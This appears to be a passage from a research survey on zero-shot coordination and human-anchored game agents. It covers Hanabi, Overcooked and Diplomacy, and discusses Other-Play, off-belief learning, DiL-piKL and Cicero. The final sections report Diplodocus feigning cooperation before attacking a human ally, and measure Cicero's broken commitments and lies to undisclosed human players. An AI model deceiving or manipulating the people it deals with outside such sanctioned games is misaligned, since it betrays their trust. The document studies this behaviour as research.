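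Most of these methods select an equilibrium by its payoffs. In the stag hunt, one equilibrium is better for everyone, so separate developers who all aimed for the highest total would train compatible agents. Payoffs do not help two Hanabi agents choose among 120 versions of a colour code. The SAD agents already scored within about a point of the maximum with their own partners, so pushing that score higher would have done little to raise the 2.52 they scored with strangers.

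## Training for unfamiliar partners without human data

Two designers who know that their agents will play Hanabi together can agree on a code beforehand. Hu and colleagues ask what designers should agree on when they do not yet know which game their agents will face. In their example, firms separately build self-driving cars that will meet every day in new traffic situations.

In the zero-shot coordination problem, designers agree on a learning rule, which is a procedure that takes the description of a common-interest game and returns a policy for each player. They then find out what the game is and run the rule separately. Each designer keeps the policy for one player and discards the rest, and the kept policies play together without any practice. The best learning rule has the highest expected payoff when these policies meet. Self-play is also a learning rule, but a poor one by this standard,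 as the SAD agents showed in Hanabi.

In zero-shot coordination, agents need to do well only with partners whose designers follow the same rule. Older research on "ad hoc teamwork" has a more demanding goal, since an agent must join a team that may have learned in any way. Zero-shot coordination instead lets the designers shape every member of the team, so they can look for policies that are easy to find independently, even if a team that trained together would never choose them.

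### Ten levers

Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can only pull at random, so each one's expected payoff is 0.1.

Now suppose that one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1. Two players who choose at random among the nine better levers have an expected payoff of 1/9, or about 0.11. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9 every time. It is the only lever with a different payoff, so both can identify it without shared labels for the levers. Self-play misses this solution because a team that trains together can always settle on one of the levers that pay 1.

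If the partner pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise chooses among the other nine at random, pulling the odd lever earns 0.9q on average and pulling any other earns (1 − q)/9. The odd lever is therefore better only when q is above about 0.11. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that an agent trained to do well with self-play agents would choose among the nine at random. The best lever therefore depends on the partner's learning rule.

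### Other-Play

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the nine equal levers or two colours in Hanabi. If φ is a symmetry and π is a policy, φ(π) is the policy that does the same thing under the new labels. Write J for the expected payoff that the players share. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). Other-Play, the rule that Hu and colleagues propose, looks instead for

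max over π of [average over symmetries φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))],

with every symmetry equally likely. The agent must do well with a partner who plays in the same way but may have attached the labels differently.

This takes only a small change to training. At the start of each training game, the program picks a random symmetry for each player and applies it to everything that player sees and does. In Hanabi, a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. If an agent uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", its partner sees the hint in a random colour, so it misreads the hint four times out of five.

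The game with one card and two coloured lights shows why such codes no longer develop. Its expected payoff was ½ + ½ × s × r, where s and r measure how the two players use the lights. Swapping the lights for one player changes the sign of r. The average payoff over swapped and unswapped games is therefore ½ for any s and r, so training no longer favours either meaning for red.

Hu and colleagues also argue that no learning rule can do better. Relabelling the game in the same way for both players changes nothing, so scrambling one player's labels has the same average effect as scrambling both players' labels independently. If the game comes without labels, a rule that can produce a policy must be equally likely to produce each relabelled version of it. Whatever rule the designers adopt, their agents will therefore play together as if their labels had been scrambled independently, and Other-Play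 picks the policy that does best in that situation. Neither designer gains by switching to a different rule while the other keeps Other-Play.

In Hanabi, adding Other-Play to SAD raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the score with familiar partners stayed at about 24. Combining Other-Play with the auxiliary task of predicting which of one's own cards are safe to play raised cross-play to 22.07, compared with 17.65 for the auxiliary task alone. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, but those with larger networks found more varied strategies and coordinated less well. One of the worst partners used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours during training does not prevent this convention, because it treats all colours alike.

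Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. To reduce the effect of lucky deals, both agents played the same 20 decks, each with a different person. People averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. These averages include points from games in which they lost all their lives, which would score zero under the usual rules. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two.

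The self-play agent was a reasonable baseline for Other-Play in this test. It was a published agent that had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other random seeds, and its average fell by more than half when its partner was a person. Twenty games are too few to measure the difference between the two agents precisely, and the agents may have differed in more than the use of Other-Play.

### When symmetry leaves a choice

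The optimality argument assumes that Other-Play has a single best solution. Treutlein and colleagues give a small game in which it has two. In each of two rounds, two players each pull one of two levers. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round.

In the first round they can only choose at random, and they match half the time. After a match, both know which lever they just pulled, so they can both repeat it or both switch to the other one. After a mismatch they choose at random again. Either plan earns ½ on average, and Other-Play rates the two equally. But if one player's plan is to repeat and the other's is to switch, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average falls to −½. When Treutlein and colleagues trained agents with Other-Play, about half the runs learned each plan.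 They suggest that a similar conflict may explain part of the roughly eight-point gap between familiar partners and strangers that remained when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD.

"A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination" defines a label-free coordination game, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with its own random labels and runs a learning rule on it. The resulting policies are translated back to the original labels and play together. Other-Play is not always the best rule for this game, but adding a way to break ties makes it the best. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights turned each possible course of play into a number, and a policy's score was the average of these numbers. Before scoring, the program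 replaced labels with the order in which they first appeared, so the score did not depend on the designer's labels. With up to 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs coordinated almost as well as the theory allows.

Treutlein and colleagues regard this success as a problem for the definition. A network with random weights favours "repeat" or "switch" only by chance, so designers who share one have agreed on an arbitrary convention, which zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues would accept a tie-breaker that people might find independently, such as a preference for simpler policies, which favours "repeat".

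In another of their games, even a sensible tie-breaker would not help. One player has an extra task in the last round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. After a mismatch, every best solution under Other-Play has one particular player change levers while the other keeps the same one. The choice of which player should change seems arbitrary. Having both choose at random until they match would be more natural, but it would score lower in the label-free game.

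They therefore propose letting designers share high-level ideas about training but not seeds, parameters or code. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and leave a formal definition to later work.

### Off-belief learning

Most of the codes in Hanabi depend on what players read into each other's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, attack this directly. Their toy example is the Cat & Dog game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. Alice has four options:

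- leave a light off, at no cost
- turn the light on, at no cost
- remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, at a cost of 5
- bail out, which ends the game with a payoff of 1.

If Alice doesn't bail out, Bob either guesses or bails out. A correct guess adds 10 to the shared payoff, a wrong guess subtracts 10, and bailing out adds 0.5.

Alice and Bob learn to use the light through self-play. As in the game with coloured lights, this scores the maximum, here 10, with a familiar partner, but players from different training runs get −10 about half the time. Removing the barrier scores 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner who guesses what he sees.

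An agent that uses off-belief learning interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had chosen them, but expects everyone to play well from now on. If π₀ is the base policy and π₁ the policy it is learning, the value of an action a after history h is

Q(a | h) = average over states s of [payoff from taking a in s and following π₁ afterwards],

where the probability of each state s is what it would be if π₀ had produced h. The agent then chooses actions with high values.

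Suppose π₀ acts at random. When Bob sees the light, he assumes Alice chose it at random, so he learns nothing about the pet. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he bails out for 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet and will guess correctly. Alice therefore values the light at 0.5, bailing out at 1 and removing the barrier at 5. In the experiment, ten independent runs all learned to remove the barrier and earned 5 when paired with one another. Language models often choose the light instead, and Hayler, Chirra and colleagues found in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) that pairs of different models averaged well below 5.

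Off-belief learning has only one solution for a given base policy π₀, apart from errors in training. At a player's last move, π₀ determines the player's beliefs, which determine the value of each action. Those values determine the best action one move earlier, and so on back to the start. The calculation never depends on what a partner happened to learn. A small amount of randomness in the choice of actions keeps ties from producing more than one solution.

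The proof requires players to take turns. If two drivers choose sides of the road at the same moment, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and off-belief learning is the same as self-play. The designers can order the choices without letting the second driver see the first one's choice, but the resulting policy may depend on who goes first, so they would also have to agree on the order.

In Hanabi, a first-level agent takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green. Hu and colleagues found that such agents averaged 20.92 with familiar partners and 20.85 in cross-play, so conventions account for only about the last four of the game's 25 points. The researchers then repeated the process, using each level as the base policy for the next. A second-level agent assumes that a hint came from someone who shares useful facts, so it can infer more than the hint's literal content.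 Cross-play scores rose to 23.24 at the second level and 23.76 at the fourth.

Off-belief learning ignores signals that have no direct effect on payoffs, which is a handicap when players have no other way to communicate. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) tests agents on a game of hints and guesses where players need such signals to coordinate, and reports that off-belief learning does poorly there.

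### Reasoning in levels

K-level reasoning comes from behavioural economics, where it describes how people play unfamiliar games. A level-0 player acts at random, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. As in off-belief learning, every level follows from a starting point that the designers share. Unlike in off-belief learning, a level-1 player also expects its partner to act at random in the future. In Cat & Dog, if Bob chooses among his three options at random, removing the barrier earns (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5 on average, or about −4.8, so a level-1 Alice bails out for a reward of 1.

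Hu and colleagues had tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi for their Other-Play paper, without success. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found that it failed largely because the levels were trained one after another, so each learned the quirks of one fixed partner. When they trained five levels this way, for a day each, the fifth scored 17.17 in cross-play. It scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent from its own run but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. The pairs from different runs also lost all their lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% for pairs from the same run.

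Training all five levels at the same time, for one day in total, raised cross-play to 22.14. Each agent's partner kept changing and was close to random early in training, so the agent had fewer quirks to exploit. The researchers also trained one more agent alongside the others as a best response to the whole set, with most weight on the top levels, and it reached 23.29.

Cui and colleagues present this as a simple engineering decision, and it illustrates why Treutlein and colleagues found it hard to separate ideas from details. Two designers who agreed only on "k-level reasoning with five levels" could easily have implemented different versions.

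### Randomness alone

A simpler method has since done better than all of these in two-player Hanabi. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play with a standard learning algorithm. The main change was a larger entropy bonus than usual. Such algorithms often include this bonus, which rewards agents for acting unpredictably, so that they keep exploring. The following game, in which both players get the payoff shown, illustrates the effect of a large bonus.

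| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on the first or the second action and earns 2, but players from different runs average 0. The third action earns 1 with any partner. Suppose a player's probability of choosing the first action exceeds that of the second by a small amount d. The partner then earns 4d more from the first action than from the second and shifts towards it, so the imbalance grows. An entropy bonus pulls the two probabilities back together. If it is strong enough, d shrinks to zero and the third action becomes the most likely. After training, Forkel and colleagues make each agent always take its most likely action, which here is the third.

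They prove that in every common-interest game of finite length, a strong enough bonus leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. The proof covers an idealised learner that follows the exact direction of improvement and stores a separate entry for every history. They extended the result to learners that take noisy steps in an earlier version of the paper, but found a mistake in that part and now present it as a conjecture.

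In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a weak bonus of 0.01 scored 24.51 with familiar partners and 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the bonus to 0.05 increased the cross-play score to 24.45 and left the score with familiar partners almost unchanged at 24.48. With five players, agents scored 0.32 in cross-play with a bonus of 0.01, and between 21 and 24 with a bonus of 0.08, depending on the network. Each two-player run took a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor. Six levels of off-belief learning took more than 240 hours and reached 24.30.

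The method fails when the best safe policy requires a partner to be reliable. Forkel and colleagues use a version of Cat & Dog in which either player can bail out for a reward of 1, and removing the barrier carries a penalty of 8. Removing the barrier still earns 2, the best result possible without relying on a code. But if the bonus is strong enough to prevent codes, Bob makes so many random mistakes during training that Alice learns to bail out. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents did as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones only when the bonus was so strong that they hardly learned to play.

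### Different code for the same rule

Separate designers would each write their own program, so cross-play between random seeds of a single program could overstate how well their agents would coordinate. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026). They built 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai that differed in details such as the type of network, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies, and discarded 11 versions that played badly even with familiar partners.

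Among the remaining versions, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions. The difference is well within the margin of error, so testing across seeds did not overstate robustness here. But the same researchers wrote all 22 versions, which probably differ less than versions written by separate teams working only from a published description. The test also covers only one game, one learning rule and one underlying algorithm. Some details had large effects in the earlier Hanabi results, where raising the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 added nine points and training the levels of k-level reasoning together added five.

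### Partners who follow another rule

Human partners have not agreed to use an agent's learning rule. According to *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), research on zero-shot coordination has drifted towards agents that work well with others trained with the same algorithm, without requiring them to work with people or other unknown partners. Keane Lucas and Ross Allen had raised a similar concern when they proposed Any-Play, which adds a reward for varied behaviour to self-play. Wolski and colleagues describe Any-Play as aiming at a harder test that pairs agents trained with different algorithms.

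Hu and colleagues, and later Cui and colleagues, tried something like this in Hanabi with three outside partners that the tested agents had not trained with. Rank Bot comes from Other-Play and mostly hints numbers to tell its partner what to play. Colour Bot is similar but received an extra reward for hinting colours early in training. Clone Bot learned to imitate people from about 209,000 games on a website.

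| Training method | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| K-level, levels in turn | 17.17 | 12.36 | 14.80 | 13.03 |
| K-level, levels together | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
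| K-level, with best response | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

Other-Play does well with Rank Bot, which is one of its own agents, and very badly with Colour Bot. It scores higher in cross-play than first-level off-belief learning but five points lower with Clone Bot, so cross-play is a poor guide to which of these two methods would suit a human partner. Between the second and fourth levels of off-belief learning, the score with Colour Bot rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46.

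Every method in the table scores at least four points lower with Clone Bot than with an agent from another run. Clone Bot's own weak play may explain some of this loss. In the three-player game, Clone Bot scored only 17.46 with copies of itself, and off-belief learning scored at most 14.09 with Clone Bot. The difference between 16.76 and 16.59 in the last column is too small to rank the two best methods. Cui and colleagues claimed the record for k-level reasoning, but they listed a score of 16.00 for off-belief learning.

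### Training with many partners

Another approach is to train with a large pool of partners in the hope that some of them resemble whoever the agent meets later. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) train one agent as a best response to such a pool and reward its members for producing different courses of play. In Hanabi, agents trained this way did better in cross-play than agents trained by self-play or with a pool that lacked the reward.

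Most of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. They have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues built a pool of partners of varying skill from 32 self-play runs with different seeds. They saved each agent at the start of training, halfway to its final score, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners without extra training. They then trained a new agent to play with these partners, a method they call fictitious co-play.

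The unskilled partners were essential. With a partner that imitated people, the new agent delivered 10.6 dishes per game when trained with the full pool, but only 4.7 when the pool contained just the fully trained agents. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Adding different network designs to the full pool did not improve the results. In games with people, fictitious co-play scored higher than both self-play and an agent trained with an imitation of human players, and people preferred it as a partner. However, the researchers recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of this data for the imitation, so the result does not show that an agent trained with a better model of people would also score lower than fictitious co-play.

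Partners can also differ in ways that don't affect whether others can work with them. A measure based on movements counts two cooks as different if they reach the same stove by different routes, even though a third cook could work with either. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore builds a pool in which each new pair must do well together but badly with the existing members.

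This creates an incentive to cheat. A cook can put a plate in an odd place at the start, watch whether its partner picks it up, and stop working if the partner doesn't. The pair then scores badly with everyone else, even if it cooks in an ordinary way. To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues add training games that begin with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners' moves and switch without warning to a familiar partner. An agent that stops working because of a strange opening now loses points it could have earned. In a simpler game where two players move along a line, this training reduced how often pairs deliberately stepped off the line with outsiders, from 16% of games to none.

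Sarkar and colleagues tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen where the cooks easily block each other. The agent trained with the full method averaged 3.68, the one without the safeguard 2.48, the one trained with a pool based on differences in movement 2.24, and the self-play agent 2.08. People who played with an expert human partner averaged 3.25. The pool contained eight conventions, and 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the one that plain self-play had found. The self-play agent still had the lowest average, evidently because no one in the study followed a single convention throughout.

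Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind*, produced what was by several measures the most varied pool of training partners yet for Overcooked, but the agent they trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. They conclude that a pool's diversity is a poor indicator of how well the resulting agent will do. *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination* varies the task rather than the partners. Its agents train with a single partner on kitchens from a generator that can produce billions of them, so a habit that works in only one kitchen is of little use.

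### What the partners must share

All the learning rules assume that the designers are working on the same game. Label-free coordination lets them use different names for the levers, but they must agree on each lever's reward. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, which can be hard to compute, and a common tie-breaker if several solutions remain. Off-belief learning requires the designers to choose the same base policy and number of levels, and the same order of moves if players act simultaneously. It also needs a simulator that can restart from hypothetical states. K-level reasoning needs a common level-0 policy and, judging by the Hanabi results, a common training schedule. Agents trained with an entropy bonus were almost fully compatible only when their bonuses were both high and similar.

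A designer who trains with a pool of partners does not need any such agreement. But the pool has to contain partners similar enough to the ones the agent will meet, and the designer cannot work out which those are from the rules of the game. In Overcooked, a pool of self-play agents at different stages of training happened to prepare an agent well for playing with people. In Hanabi, the self-play agent that did well with other seeds scored 9.15 with people, so a pool of similar agents might have been much less useful.

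These methods also rely on the players having the same payoffs. When players prefer different equilibria, as in the dollar game, their designers would also disagree about which learning rule to share.

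## Agents anchored to human play in Diplomacy and Hanabi

People who play Diplomacy or Hanabi online already share conventions, and the records of their games contain many examples. A designer whose agent will play with people can learn the conventions from these records instead of looking for a rule that other designers might also adopt. But the records also contain the players' mistakes, and an agent that learns to avoid the mistakes may abandon the conventions too.

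### Imitation alone and reward alone

An imitation network learns to predict the move a person made in each recorded position. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that in chess, Go and Diplomacy such networks play worse than the people they imitate. The networks are least reliable in positions that rarely occur in the records, and one bad move can lead to more such positions.

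SearchBot, which Jonathan Gray and colleagues published in 2020, improves on imitation by looking one turn ahead. It searches for an equilibrium of each turn much as DORA does, but its networks for suggesting orders and evaluating positions were trained on human games. The human games affect the search only through these networks, so the search itself does not favor the suggested orders that people usually give.

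Earlier tests of DORA and its variants suggested that self-play pulls agents away from human conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues measured this directly. They started one agent from human-trained networks, trained it further on reward alone, and recorded how often its top choice of orders matched the human player's in about 630 games held out from the imitation network's training. Both this agent and DORA moved away from human play as training went on. Training on reward alone does not favour human conventions, because other conventions score just as well in self-play.

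### Planning with an anchor

Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2022 called piKL. The agent plans for reward but pays a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, which is a policy learned by imitating people. If π is the agent's policy for the turn and τ is the anchor, the agent maximises

u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ),

where u(π) is its expected payoff given what the others do, and λ sets the size of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

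D(π ‖ τ) = sum over a of π(a) log [π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero if the two policies are the same and large if the agent often gives orders that people almost never give.

On each turn, piKL simulates many rounds of choices by all the players. Let Q(a) be the average payoff that order a would have earned against the others' choices so far. In the next round, the player chooses a with a probability proportional to

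exp { [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / (κ + λ) }.

The number κ keeps early choices varied and shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The probability of an order then becomes proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), which is how often people choose it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its payoff.

Suppose 99 people in 100 would give one order, and one in 100 would give another whose expected score is 0.04 higher. The table shows how often a piKL player gives the better order.

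| λ | Probability of the rarer order |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 36% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

With a large λ, the player does little more than imitate human play. With a small λ, it chooses orders by their payoffs and uses the anchor mainly to decide between orders of nearly equal value.

The anchor can also determine which equilibrium the search finds. In the driving game, where a match pays 1 and a crash −10, suppose that people keep left nine times in ten. If each driver at first thinks the other is equally likely to choose either side, the payoffs favour neither side, so the anchor tips both drivers towards the left. Each then has a better reason to keep left in the next round. The penalty eliminates the equilibrium in which both keep right only if λ is above about 2. A smaller penalty can still guide the search towards the human convention, but both keeping right remains an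 equilibrium.

In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found that piKL predicted people's moves at least as well as imitation, while playing much better. This makes sense if people also plan. An imitation network that misjudges a position may give a blunder substantial probability, and piKL lowers that probability because the blunder has a low payoff.

### One λ for other players and another for the agent

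A good partner may need to play differently from the people it plays with. For example, a driver who expects others to keep left nine times in ten should keep left every time. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore separated the agent's model of other players from its own choice of orders.

Their method, DiL-piKL, draws a new λ for each player in every round of the search. A player with a high λ behaves much like the imitation network, and one with a low λ plans more freely, so the search models a population of players who differ in how closely they follow habit. In their experiments, the four values 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 were equally likely. The agent chose its own orders with λ fixed at 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it used higher values throughout, including 0.01 for itself. This made its openings more varied and more like those of people.

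The researchers trained an agent called Diplodocus by replacing regret matching in DORA's training loop with this search and keeping the human anchor fixed throughout. They trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low learned from games in which λ was either 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High learned from games in which λ was either 0.01 or 0.1.

For comparison, they also trained BRBot, which learned to play the best response to the imitation network. In its training games, one player had no penalty and the other six imitated people. Its weaknesses are that it plays as if people blunder as often as the network does, and that it can learn to exploit quirks of the network that people don't share.

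The theoretical guarantees for DiL-piKL are strongest in two-player zero-sum games, where the players' latest policies converge to the single equilibrium of the game with the penalties included if both players use it. For seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues prove only that each player's regret, with the penalty counted, becomes small on average, so the case for using DiL-piKL in full Diplomacy is mostly experimental.

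The agents first played seven-player games against opponents from a mixed pool of eight others, all of which relied on human-trained networks. Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, where an equal share is about 14.3%. The agent that started from human networks and kept their suggestions during self-play scored 20%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. SearchBot scored 7%, partly because its network was older, since a similar agent with a newer network and a different search algorithm scored 14%.

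### The Diplodocus tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and each of four agents played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. Turns lasted five minutes, and each game ended at a random point so that players could not plan for a known last turn. The organisers paid people by the hour rather than by result to discourage collusion.

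| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank by Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 points | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 points | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 points | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3 points | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The person in second place averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

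Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these results do not conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The 4-point difference between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error of nearly 6. Diplodocus outscored BRBot by a wider margin in the agent-only games. The tournament was also flawed because the contractor who ran it ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

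The difference between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, almost three times its standard error. DORA had beaten leading players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, but when playing with six people it scored slightly less than an equal share. All three agents that had learned from human games did much better, including BRBot, whose method is the simplest. The tournament is therefore strong evidence for using human data in this game, but weak evidence for DiL-piKL over a plain best response to an imitation policy.

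### What expert players noticed

Three experts each judged a different set of 28 games, seven from each agent, without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak".

The experts' remarks on the other agents fit how those agents had learned. One expert thought DORA tried to cooperate but misjudged what people were likely to do. As Turkey, for example, it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. The same expert found BRBot "hyperactively trying to coordinate", sending friendly signals to every neighbour at once, which gave none of them any information.

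The experts also found weaknesses in Diplodocus as a partner. Diplodocus-High kept offering the same alliance after the other player had declined it. Diplodocus-Low seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn and sometimes abandoned one before benefiting from it.

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop the later agent Cicero, describes some of Diplodocus's more surprising play. Players traditionally rely on armies as Germany, but Diplodocus often built fleets and concentrated on Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak, yet most French players did not attack because they did not see a naval Germany as a threat. In one game as England, Diplodocus gave up its whole homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

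In another game, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly supported his units where they needed no help, which he read as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

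An anchored agent can make such moves because its own λ is very small. At λ = 0.0001, an order that only one person in 100 would give becomes the more likely choice once it adds about 0.0005 to the expected score. The human data mainly affect what the agent expects of the other players. The naval opening works because people playing France have a fixed idea of what a dangerous Germany looks like, and it would be riskier against people who had learned to expect it.

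Zijlstra has since adopted part of this style. When under attack, he now heads for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia instead of protecting his home centres. He still avoids the full German opening. He thinks it might raise his average, but he dislikes the risk of throwing away a game he could have done well in.

### Cicero: planning and dialogue

In the full game of Diplomacy, players exchange private messages before they write their orders. Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, combines DiL-piKL with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the language model further on about 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the webDiplomacy site. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin and colleagues describe a cycle that Cicero repeats whenever it sends or receives a message:

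1. An imitation model predicts what Cicero and one other player will do, given the board and their conversation so far. These predictions serve as the anchor.
2. DiL-piKL shifts the predictions towards orders that would benefit each player. Cicero does this separately for every other player, because conversations are private.
3. Cicero chooses the orders that do best against the predictions, with a small penalty for orders that would be unlikely given its own messages.
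4. These orders, together with orders for the recipient, form the "intent" of the next message. For the recipient, Cicero picks whatever helps Cicero most among the orders that the recipient is likely to give.
5. The language model writes a message that fits the intent.
6. Filters reject messages that are nonsensical, that contradict the intent, or that would lower Cicero's expected score.

The fifth step works only if the language model has learned how messages relate to plans. Players' eventual orders were a poor guide to what they had meant in a message, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on conversations that appeared truthful, and used it to label each message with the plan it expressed. Experts judged 93% of the language model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model did not receive the plan.

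In one example, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England. It proposes that they both turn to other targets. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85% probability that England's fleet will withdraw, and pulls back its own. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and keeps its defences in place. If England agrees on the condition that Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves the armies where they are.

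Cicero weighs another player's promise when it predicts that player's orders, and has no separate test for lying. A promise changes the anchor, which makes the promised orders more likely in the prediction. The payoffs then make them less likely if the player would gain by breaking the promise. People can therefore influence Cicero by talking to it, but only to a limited extent can they talk it into harming itself.

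### Forty anonymous games

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, and a game took at most two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames. webDiplomacy had told its users that the site took part in AI research, but nobody told these players that an AI was in their games.

Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. No player showed suspicion of an AI in messages during the games, though one voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts afterwards.

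This is strong evidence that Cicero could do well among this league's players. It does not show how much the messages contributed, because the researchers did not enter a silent version of Cicero.

### Tactics, persuasion or deception

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate Cicero's tactics from its diplomacy. They first ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages and the other four not. The three sent ordinary messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in the rest. Cicero gained little from talking to its own copies. The most useful kind of message gained it 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

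The researchers then arranged 24 games, each with two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. They told everyone beforehand that a computer was playing and allowed ten minutes per turn. Cicero won 20 games. This overstates its advantage, because its copies held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if every place had an equal chance. But Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

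To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then issued an order that the sender had suggested and that was not in the recipient's original plan. People and Cicero each attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages. When the recipient was a person, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts and Cicero in 10.9%.

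The evidence on deception supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. By an automatic count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, so small differences in these rates mean little. People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, twice the share for messages from other people. They also reported lying more to Cicero than to one another.

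These results suggest that Cicero won mainly through tactics. It may still have been more persuasive in the anonymous league than in these games, because people who know a computer is present may discount its proposals. A low success rate would then partly reflect their distrust.

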